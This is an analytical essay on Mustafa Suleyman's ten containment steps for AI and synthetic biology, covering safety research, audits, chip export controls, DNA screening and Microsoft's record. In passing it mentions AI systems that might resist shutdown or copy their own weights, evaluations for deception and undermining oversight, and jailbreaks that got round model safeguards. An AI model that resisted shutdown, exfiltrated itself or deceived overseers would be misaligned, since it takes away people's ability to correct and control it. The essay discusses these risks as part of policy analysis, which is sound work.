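# Suleyman's ten steps toward containment of AI and synthetic biology

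## What Suleyman means by containment and why he thinks it necessary

*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, is a 2023 book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He was running the start-up Inflection AI when the book appeared and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, so he competes in the industry he wants to restrain. The book is written in the first person as Suleyman, and critics treat the argument as his.

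Suleyman titles his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and his thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible," then offers ten steps toward containment in the fourteenth and last. In *AI's Wave*, a review for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) estimate that he spends three-fourths of the book arguing that containment is not possible. How far he can answer that argument in the last chapter depends largely on what "containment" means.

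### The definition

In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In a passage from the third chapter, which the publisher reprinted as *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman extends this to any stage of a technology's development or deployment. He adds that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place.

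Suleyman defines containment as an ability, so a society that could shut a technology down but chooses to leave it running has contained it. His definition also covers actions that differ greatly in strength, from monitoring a technology, which restricts nobody, to closing it down, which restricts everybody. A defender and a critic of containment can therefore easily have different things in mind.

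Suleyman wants this ability to extend beyond the laboratory because inventors lose control of what they release. Thomas Edison intended the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and he was horrified that most people just wanted music. Refrigerator makers unintentionally damaged the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons. Suleyman calls such outcomes "revenge effects". The containment problem is his term for technology's tendency to spread widely and produce effects that nobody can predict or control.

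The term *containment* comes from the Cold War. In February 1946 the American diplomat George Kennan cabled Washington from Moscow to urge resistance to Soviet expansion, and containment then defined American foreign policy for four decades, as Scott Shapiro recalls in his 2023 review for the *Guardian*. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) borrows the breadth of Kennan's programme, which combined economic and cultural pressure with hard power. But he seeks a balance of power between humans and their tools, and in an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* he said that he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

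Suleyman thinks containment has to include safety engineering, the ownership of companies and what the public demands, as well as law. He considers regulation necessary but not enough, because regulators move too slowly for the technology, a point from chapter 13 that SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave* highlights. In the 2024 essay, he would completely seal off only a few things, particularly rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens, rather than AI in general.

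Containment also differs from alignment, which is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A system could be perfectly aligned in that sense and still be uncontained. If it helps whoever runs it, and anyone can run it, it will help someone who wants to poison people. Alignment does not apply to a machine that prints DNA, because the machine has no aims.

### The argument

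The case for containment comes down to five claims.

1. Foundational technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. Four features make AI and synthetic biology harder to hold than earlier technologies.
3. Commercial, national and scientific incentives drive their development on.
4. Uncontrolled spread risks catastrophe, while total control or renunciation leads to dystopia or decline.
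5. Containment must therefore be possible.

Suleyman draws on history to show that technologies spread. By his count, Europe had one printing press when Johannes Gutenberg invented it in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Countries such as France and Italy each produced a few hundred thousand manuscripts per century in the Middle Ages; a hundred years later, each was producing around 400,000 books a year. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented the first practical automobile in 1885. A little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a "very partial and uneasy exception" to this pattern. Powerful states tried to hold back the printing press and the mechanical loom, but such efforts usually failed, according to SuperSummary's account of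 the book.

The four features are asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy. Asymmetry means that a small group can do damage, or mount a defence, far out of proportion to its size. The book's example, which SuperSummary retells, comes from the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A hastily assembled group of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted drones with small explosives, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and helped turn back a Russian force.

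Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technology improves. According to Suleyman's 2024 essay, the computation used to train large AI models grew by a factor of a billion in a decade. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would give a factor of 32 over the same period. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast the technology improved, because developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer, but that spending is part of what Suleyman fears.

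Omni-use is Suleyman's word for generality. The tools that let a biologist cure a disease could also let someone cause one, which is the example Shapiro focuses on. A wide range of uses makes a technology commercially attractive but also hard to police, because a rule that blocks a harmful use tends to block useful ones too. Autonomy is a system's capacity to act without a person directing each step. Suleyman proposed testing this by giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on Amazon in a few months. In 2023 he expected an AI to manage this with a few human interventions within a year, and fully on its own within three to five years.

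Suleyman and Bhaskar list three incentives behind these features: competition between states, enormous financial rewards, and an open, distributed culture of research. They expect scores of state and non-state actors to race ahead whatever regulators do. The three incentives are fairly independent. A government that taxed away the profits would still face foreign rivals, and a truce between rival states would not stop researchers from publishing.

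Suleyman's fourth claim, which he calls the dilemma, is about why it matters that these technologies will be hard to contain. If they spread freely, he foresees AI-powered cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. Each may be unlikely, but he thinks even a slim chance of them demands urgent attention. If governments respond by controlling the technologies tightly, they will need so much surveillance that it creates a dystopia of its own. Suleyman doubts that states or companies would unilaterally stop developing such valuable technologies, and he argues that stopping is dangerous anyway, because technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and lose the capacity to solve their problems. He calls the remaining course between openness and closure the narrow path, and he expects it to narrow further as the technologies get cheaper and more powerful.

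Suleyman attributes the lack of a plan to "pessimism aversion", the habit, especially among elites, of dismissing accounts of the future that seem too dark. A few years after founding DeepMind, he warned a dozen technology leaders that AI would put large numbers of people out of work and that "the pitchforks are coming", but they were unmoved. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor pointed out that DNA synthesizers now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, fit on a garage bench, and might let one person kill a billion others. The audience squirmed and objected, and then everyone, including Suleyman, went to dinner.

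### Does the argument hold?

The fifth claim does not follow from the other four, which support the claim that disaster is likely unless people contain these technologies. That makes containment necessary for avoiding disaster, but something can be necessary and still impossible, as a cure is for a patient with an incurable disease. Concluding that containment is possible requires the further assumption that disaster is avoidable, which is in doubt. The claims about spread and incentives count against that assumption. Suleyman and Bhaskar end their first chapter by conceding that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" and then insisting that "for all our sakes" it must be. A reviewer for the Raspberry Pi Official Magazine objected that the solution offered at the end was the same containment Suleyman had dismissed at the start.

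It seems fairer to read "must" as an expression of resolve. Trying is reasonable even at poor odds when failure would be ruinous and nobody has proved success impossible. But on that reading, the proof that containment can work has to come from the ten steps.

Suleyman's definition makes containment more achievable than his chapter titles suggest. In the Axios interview he named aircraft as a technology that people have successfully contained, through "an extremely strict licensing regime", even though aircraft have spread all over the world. A law of spread is therefore an obstacle to keeping a technology out of people's hands altogether, but not to keeping a common technology safe. However, for an engineered virus, or an AI model that anyone can copy, keeping it out of people's hands may be the kind of containment that matters.

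Suleyman draws the law of spread from pickaxes, ploughs, pottery, photography, phones and planes, but people call these technologies foundational because they spread. An invention that stayed expensive, or that a government suppressed early, would not be on the list. A fair test would take everything that looked promising at some past date and count how many of those technologies spread. In the book, Suleyman limits the law to "almost every" foundational technology, but he drops the "almost" in the 2024 essay.

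Shapiro offers two counterexamples. The first is AI research, which has gone through "winters", long periods in which early promise stalled and funding fell. In the second, a scientist in China announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born with genes he had altered. He was universally condemned, a court sent him to prison for three years, and Shapiro, writing in 2023, knew of no similar reports since. The winters are weak evidence, since they delayed AI without stopping it, and the new one Shapiro thought possible has not come. The gene-editing case is stronger, because it shows law and disgust holding back a biological technique that was already feasible. Yet editing embryos promised modest profits and no military advantage, while AI promises a great deal of both. That suggests Suleyman's argument depends mostly on the incentives and would be only slightly weaker without the law of history.

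Mitcham and Fuchs object to the picture of a wave. It implies that any society trying to restrict a new technology is fighting the tide, and they expect professional historians of technology to find it simplistic. They don't give the historians' reasons, but one could be that investors, legislators and customers can direct a technology in ways that nobody can direct a tide. Suleyman partly agrees. He writes that a technology that damages lives has failed, and that this kind of failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" but depends on governance, power and use. A few pages earlier, though, he says that expansion is technology's "inherent nature". His ten steps make sense only if people's decisions matter more than this tendency to expand.

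Another complaint, made by Peter McCluskey in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure looks like. McCluskey says the threat is to nation-states in one place and to the species much later, and that the tone is calmer than either would warrant. He also says he can only guess at the meaning of containment from the advice for achieving it. That is too strong, since the book's glossary defines the term. The book also lists dangers and describes at least one failure in detail, in which an engineered virus with a fatality rate near Ebola's kills more than a billion people within months. But it sets no threshold for failure. Suleyman says technology has failed when it is damaging "in the aggregate", but he gives no way of adding up the damage, so it is hard to say how much surveillance or delay a given step would be worth.

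Suleyman's charge of pessimism aversion does not answer any of these critics. It may well describe the people at the seminar, but a motive for ignoring an argument is not evidence that the argument is right. Mitcham and Fuchs also wonder whether Suleyman, in his faith in global rules, is "practicing the pessimism-aversion he otherwise warns against".

### How the meaning has shifted

In the book, containment is something society does to a technology. Since late 2025, Suleyman has more often used the word for something a developer does to an AI system. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay announcing a new research team at Microsoft, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone could contain a system built to keep getting smarter than people. He uses "contain" to mean "secure and control", and "align" to mean making the system "care" enough about humans not to harm them.

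In that essay he proposes building a different kind of superintelligence, the term for AI that goes far beyond human performance. "Humanist" systems would tend to specialise in one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. His example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a set of notoriously hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Human doctors solve about 20 per cent at best. He argues that such systems would be easier to contain because they are narrower.

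The proposal addresses two of the four features from 2023 through design choices. Specialisation is meant to remedy omni-use, and limits on independent action are meant to remedy autonomy. The proposal does less about asymmetry, since a system that knows only biology could still be a formidable weapon. It does nothing about the incentives. Suleyman acknowledges this when he writes of a "collective action problem" in which less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely.

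In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were "red lines" for the release of superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In a post on X, which LatestLY (2026) covered on 11 January, he wrote, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely," as quoted in the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*. The report explains containment as enforcing limits and restricting a system's agency. By September, Suleyman (2026) was treating "alignment and containment" as a single challenge, that of controlling something more capable than all of humanity, in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, which argues against treating AIs as conscious.

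The newer sense is easier to test, because an engineer can check whether a system stays within its permissions, while there is no comparable check for whether a civilisation has kept control of AI. It also covers much less, since a company could contain all its own models while a rival, or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of another model, leaves theirs uncontained. Suleyman has not entirely given up the older sense, as he still asks every laboratory, start-up and government to take part in the 2025 essay. But someone who had read only the post on X would think containment was an engineering task, and only the first of the ten steps is mainly about engineering.

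### The ten steps

Suleyman asks readers to picture the steps as concentric circles. At the centre are the relatively few people who build the technologies, and each wider circle brings in more of society. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the whole as a "hard, nested set of constraints" that runs from code and DNA out to international treaties. From the inside outward, with a tenth step that binds the others together, they are:

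1. Technical safety: research and engineering to reduce harm and keep control, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits: checks that systems and their safeguards work as their builders intend.
3. Choke points: restrictions at narrow stages of supply, such as advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: developers who build in controls from the start, and critics who learn to build.
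5. Businesses: companies whose structure joins profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: states that build technology themselves, regulate it and cushion its effects.
7. Alliances: treaties and common rules that cross borders, as nuclear agreements do.
8. Culture: a habit among scientists and engineers of owning up to failures and sharing the lessons.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone responsible for the other steps.
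10. Coherence: work to make the other nine reinforce one another.

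## Steps one to three: safety research, audits and choke points

### Technical safety

Suleyman's first step is to fund far more research on AI safety and biosafety, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By his count, only a few hundred people were working on AI safety when he wrote, out of tens of thousands of AI researchers. He would make companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety, and he wants advanced systems rigorously tested before release. The hardest task is building a "bulletproof off switch", Suleyman and Bhaskar's term for a way to close down any technology that threatens to run out of control.

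Suleyman has some grounds for thinking that safety research would produce results. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to work on global problems, he recalled that critics of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had expected such models always to be racist and toxic, but developers found that they could control larger models better. He also said that the field needed ten times as many people working on misalignment.

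Mitcham and Fuchs, in their review for Issues in Science and Technology, think Apollo is the wrong comparison. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in the 1970s why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift people in its ghettos out of poverty. An international AI safety programme, they write, would be "a wicked problem of the highest order" even if it had the money. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularised the term in 1973 for problems that people cannot define without dispute and can never finish solving. President Kennedy gave Apollo a goal that anyone could check, which was to land a man on the moon and bring him home before the decade was out. Nobody can state an equivalent goal for AI safety. Suleyman partly concedes this earlier in the book, where he says that developers would have to solve alignment again for every sufficiently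 powerful system.

In *Book review*, McCluskey objects to central organisation of safety research. He says that researchers hardly agree on how to give an AI its goals, and that in some critical areas it is unclear who is even asking the right questions. One big project could discourage unusual approaches that might turn out safer. He would accept an Apollo programme in areas where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

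Much of the proposal survives both objections. The case for more money still holds, since nobody argues that governments should spend less on poverty because that work has no end point. So does the case for working on problems that engineers can test, such as whether a model will coach a novice through making a nerve agent, or whether a laboratory's air filters let a virus through. The idea of a single agency with a single mission does not survive. Medical research may be a better model than Apollo. Governments fund it through thousands of competing groups, and it produces cures even though it has no end point either.

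The mandatory share of research budgets has a different weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If larger models are easier to align, as Suleyman told 80,000 Hours, a company could even count a bigger training run as safety spending. Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023) covers a similar demand from a group that included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research funding to safety and ethical use, an even broader category.

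Testing before release has made more progress. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Outside groups examined GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work, attack computer systems, deceive people and undermine oversight, among other things. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary 30-day review window before the release of certain frontier models, the most capable of their time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, mentions the order in its newsletter *What does global governance of AI look like?* Because the review is voluntary, companies rushing to release a model can skip it, even though they need it most.

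A developer can turn off an AI model that runs only on its own servers, as the AI company Anthropic did worldwide with two of its models in June 2026 after a government order. It cannot turn off copies on other people's machines. McCluskey asks how anyone could reliably stop an AI from copying its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and Suleyman admits that some technologies "might actively resist" being shut down. Off switches are even harder to build for organisms. Researchers can give a microbe a gene that kills it outside the laboratory, but mutations break such genes, and the microbes with the broken gene survive and multiply.

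### Audits

Suleyman argues that safety measures will struggle to work if nobody can verify them. A developer has an incentive to report that its safeguards are adequate. Competitors who cannot check have reason to suspect it of cutting corners, and to cut corners themselves. An independent audit could address both problems.

Suleyman proposes several kinds of inspection, including red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its failures before anyone else does. He and Bhaskar also want records of harmful incidents, close monitoring of the data that developers use for training, and identity checks on customers of powerful AI services, like those that banks carry out. In the 2023 interview, Suleyman put a "scale audit" first on his list of legal requirements. This would establish how large a company's latest model is.

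Choosing an auditor is difficult. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that academics were risky because a doctoral student who learned one company's secrets might soon take a job with a competitor. He preferred the consultants companies already hire to break into their computer networks. They have security clearances and a commercial reason to keep secrets, and they can still state publicly whether a company meets a standard. But these firms also want to keep their clients happy to protect their business, a conflict of interest that financial auditors share.

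In practice, much of the work has gone to non-profit groups, especially METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies kept the right to approve which non-public information METR could disclose.

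In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The bank comparison overstates METR's authority, since bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

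METR's work on Anthropic shows what these terms achieve in practice. In its November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also said that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public therefore learned of an unwelcome conclusion but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. The same was true on a smaller scale of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

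*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group agrees a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Four assessors are harder to win over than one, but OpenAI can still exclude a subject when the scope is agreed, and rules on redaction can't prevent that. METR is embedded in both companies, which also suggests that few groups can do this work.

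An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law of its kind. Developers covered by the law cannot opt out of these audits, whereas they can presumably end voluntary ones such as METR's. Whether the required audits reveal more than the voluntary ones will depend on how much the auditors may see and publish. A state law also has little power over developers abroad, for whom Suleyman proposes an international audit body in step seven.

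For synthetic biology, the main proposal is to screen all DNA synthesis. Before printing a strand, a supplier compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect this to reduce biological risk substantially without unduly curbing civil liberties. That seems right, because the check applies only to a small number of orders for unusual goods.

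The law has been weaker than Suleyman's proposal. Several large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In the United States, a White House framework of April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but suppliers could still sell unscreened DNA to everybody else. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. The word "all" in Suleyman's proposal matters because someone planning an attack would look for a supplier that does not screen.

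### Choke points

Safety research and audits both take time, which Suleyman hopes to gain by restricting supply at choke points. His main example is advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. A government with influence over any of these companies can slow everyone who needs the chips. Suleyman and Bhaskar list industrial-scale cloud computing, which six companies dominate, as another choke point.

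Suleyman and Bhaskar's precedent is the restrictions the United States placed on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. Two years earlier, President Xi Jinping had told a group of scientists that China relied on imports for some critical components. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim only that such measures slow the wave for a while and in some areas. They would use the time to test the off switch, build defences, pass laws and negotiate alliances.

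Restricting access to chips will probably achieve no more than a delay. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong incentive to learn to make them, and it can retaliate in the meantime, as China did by restricting some raw materials. Developers can also do more with the same chips each year. In 2020, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Three years later, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 to 2 billion. He said the total computation needed for training had not fallen nearly as much, but the cost of running such a model had dropped sharply.

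Nvidia had designed a weaker version of its H100 chip, the H800, to stay within the American limits. In that interview Suleyman also guessed that using it slowed Chinese companies by 30 to 50 per cent. His estimate compares the two chips and does not measure the delay to Chinese AI as a whole. He added that companies could buy 50 per cent more of the weaker chips, and that he did not see them "being held back a great deal". At the low end of his range, the extra chips would make up for the lost speed, so the control would have mainly raised companies' costs. At the high end, a company would need twice as many chips. He expected the real obstacle to be the next generation of chips, which China would not get at all. In October 2023 the American government restricted the H800 too.

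Buyers could still get computing power in other ways. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could, for example, rent the use of one over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that runs export controls, restricted this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The embargoed countries include China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will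 pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt from that second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

The new rule suggests that chip controls still matter to Washington and that some chips got past them. Suleyman wants to slow the wave so that safeguards can catch up, but the controls slow only China and leave American developers free to go as fast as they can. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American company Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems able to improve themselves could soon outpace human oversight. Restricting China's access to chips does not delay the development of such systems in the United States.

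Suleyman's other estimate has fared worse. In 2023 he was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. By 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or alter, were Chinese and only some months behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. The true gap is probably longer, because DeepSeek was judging its own product and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, but it is still much less than two years.

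The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for people who can use a dangerous ability without the original developer's safeguards. It begins when a closed model shows the ability and ends when an open model matches it. A few months may be enough to repair the most urgent software flaws, but it is very little time to pass a law or develop a vaccine.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right choke points. One possible point of control comes before publication. Suleyman thought developers could remove material about biological weapons from a model's training data, and that outsiders would then find it hard to restore the model's ability in that area, but he was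 not certain.

In June 2026 the American government tried to control closed models directly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide, including those on its own staff, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users had access again the next day, according to the Future of Life Institute. A single company's servers proved a very effective choke point, much more so than chips. But the order also cut off Americans the government did not want to exclude, and it could not have worked on a model whose weights were already public.

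Biology offers fewer places to apply this kind of pressure, and it has no equivalent of ASML. Many companies sell laboratory equipment and reagents, mostly to customers doing ordinary medicine or research. Commercial DNA suppliers are the closest thing to a choke point, but buyers can avoid them by using the cheap benchtop synthesizers that Suleyman heard about at his seminar, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines. An engineered virus also needs no factory once it is spreading, because the cells it infects make the copies.

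That is why delay is only the first part of the plan in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose work Suleyman draws on. To delay an attack, Esvelt would screen DNA orders and discourage research that identifies which viruses could cause a pandemic. To detect one, he would sequence the genetic material in sewage and in samples from travellers, and look for any sequence becoming exponentially more common, which could reveal a previously unknown virus. To defend against it, he would stockpile good protective equipment for essential workers and install ultraviolet lamps in buildings to kill airborne germs. Both would work against a wide range of viruses, so people could use them without first identifying the virus or its maker.

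## Steps four to six: makers, businesses and governments

Suleyman's next three steps are about the engineers, companies and governments that would have to do the safety research, submit to the audits and enforce the limits on supply. He has spent most of his career building AI companies, so his own record is part of the evidence.

### Makers

Suleyman wants developers to build controls into their technology from the start, and he wants their critics to become developers. He writes that "credible critics must become practitioners", a line Mitcham and Fuchs quote in Issues in Science and Technology. In his view, critics have put too much faith in theoretical frameworks and in op-eds calling for regulation. He gave much of the argument to 80,000 Hours in 2023, and it goes roughly like this:

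1. People learn how to make AI safe mainly by building and testing the newest systems.
2. People who don't build learn the same things a couple of years later.
3. Criticism that arrives two years late has little effect on such a fast-moving technology.
4. Critics who want AI to be safe should therefore help to build it.

Suleyman's example was Pi, the chatbot made by his start-up Inflection AI. Inflection deliberately chose not to make Pi a general tool, so it did not write code. He said that none of the known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) worked on it. If he was right, Inflection had shown by building Pi that a chatbot could resist these prompts, which it could not have shown by writing an op-ed.

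The claim about outsiders is weaker now than it was in 2023. METR's evaluators don't build frontier models, but their access to unreleased ones gives them much of what Suleyman expected only builders to have. People can also learn without building by using openly released models. Suleyman said in the interview that letting people find the limits of such models for themselves was the easiest way to persuade them that safety mattered.

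Experience building a technology gives engineers no special authority on some questions critics might raise, such as whether the police should use a system or who should support the workers it replaces. In synthetic biology, the advice to build could even be dangerous, because someone could create a more contagious virus in order to learn how to stop it.

### Inflection's supercomputer

A critic who starts building AI may also speed up the race to develop it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was doing this, since he had argued in his book for slowing the race down. At the time, Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. It had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running and expected to have 22,000 by December 2023. Suleyman was planning training runs 10 or 100 times larger than the one that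 produced GPT-4.

Suleyman saw no danger in the training run itself, since he did not believe that size alone would make a model escape and deceive people. He said the main threat to the nation-state was the spread of power to many people, rather than the existence of large models. Concentrated power risked authoritarianism, which he considered equally bad.

He added that states, companies and researchers had such strong incentives to build these models that they would do so with or without him. By taking part, he argued, he could at least build safely and influence the rules. Inflection was one of seven companies that had just signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He also made a promise about autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself. When developers needed to step back from these capabilities, he said, "then I will.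 And we should."

His point about the spread of power is weaker now that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months. When a company advances the frontier, everyone else also gets the same abilities sooner.

The claim that his absence would change nothing may well be true of a start-up with 40 employees. But every developer can make the same claim, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The book seems to reject this excuse. According to survival8's *Ten Steps Towards Containment (Ch14)* (2026), a machine-written summary, it says that "technology will happen anyway" is no ethical defence.

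Suleyman's claim to influence is also hard to reconcile with his claim that Inflection made no difference to the race. He could reply that the pace depends on total investment, of which Inflection's was a small part, while each of seven companies negotiating with a government has real influence. That is plausible, but the voluntary commitments did not stop any of the seven from training larger models.

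### Conflicts of interest

Builders can profit from the rules they propose. In 2023 Suleyman wanted to restrict the open release of future frontier models, which would have spared his company, Inflection, some competition from free models. He told Wiblin that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but that he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he agreed and did not run an AI company, which might make the case more credible coming from him.

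Employment can also make people reluctant to criticise. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief*. His experience at the company probably won him a larger audience, which supports Suleyman's view of practitioners, but he gave the warning after leaving. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent without resigning. An employee may find it easier to say that AI in general is dangerous than to accuse their own employer of recklessness.

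### What Suleyman has done at Microsoft

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, which gave him far more money and computing power. Readers can compare his 2023 promise with what he did after the move.

Suleyman had told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence and was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. That month he said that performance gains would come from RSI, adding, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should," according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Two years earlier, he had said "we should" step back from it.

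His position on autonomy is more qualified. In his humanist superintelligence essay, he rules out "high degrees of autonomy". But in December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) he was "pretty certain" that within a year an autonomous agent would be able to buy the interviewer's Christmas presents. Pi's inability to write code had been one of its safety features, but the website where Microsoft AI publishes its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises an "agentic" coding model, which can carry out a task over many steps and is built into the programming tool GitHub Copilot.

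Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, limits autonomous work but does not ban it. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must stop at an agreed point and wait for new authorisation. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), it may not widen its own goals, and any AI system it delegates work to must obey the same limits. The model should fail at a task rather than seriously break the code to complete it.

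An engineer could test most of these rules, which makes them more useful than a general promise. But *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Microsoft is not yet using the code of conduct to train its models. A revised version will guide development from 2027. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, although the company sells access to OpenAI's models too.

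Microsoft has meanwhile been catching up with the leaders. In October 2026 it announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computation to train. In December he said Microsoft was "deliberately" staying two or three months behind the frontier because being there was very expensive (Lichtenberg, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, 2026). He also said training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were "baked into the system".

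A two-month gap does little to calm a race, because the leaders know a rival is right behind them. In 2023 Wiblin asked Suleyman about a similar policy, which he understood Anthropic to have, of staying behind other companies so as not to provoke them. Suleyman did not believe Anthropic was really holding back.

It is harder to say whether he has broken his promise to step back when it became necessary, because he gave no test for when that would be. In 2023 he put the danger of a runaway system about ten years away. More recently, Dataconomy reported that he expected AI to set its own goals, improve its own code and act autonomously within five to ten years, so he can argue that the time has not come. "Recursive self-improvement" can also describe engineers using one model to help train the next, which is much less alarming than a model that retrains itself unsupervised. Still, he is now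 pursuing something he once singled out as a reason to pause.

A more serious problem is that Suleyman's promise doesn't specify what would trigger it, so nobody can show that he has broken it, and it is of little use to a rival deciding whether to slow down. His pledge in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) to stop work on any system that might "run away from us" has the same weakness, because Microsoft would judge the risk itself. A personal promise also doesn't bind a successor. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team by August 2026.

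Suleyman has been more consistent about disclosure. In 2023 he published Inflection's chip numbers and said Google DeepMind should reveal how much computation it used to train its Gemini model. In September 2026 he called on laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", though he would not tell Herrera whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

### Businesses

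Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute doubts that Suleyman's humanist limits can last at Microsoft, which has to justify its AI spending to shareholders while its rivals race ahead. Suleyman's fifth step addresses this pressure by calling for companies whose legal structure combines profit with a social purpose.

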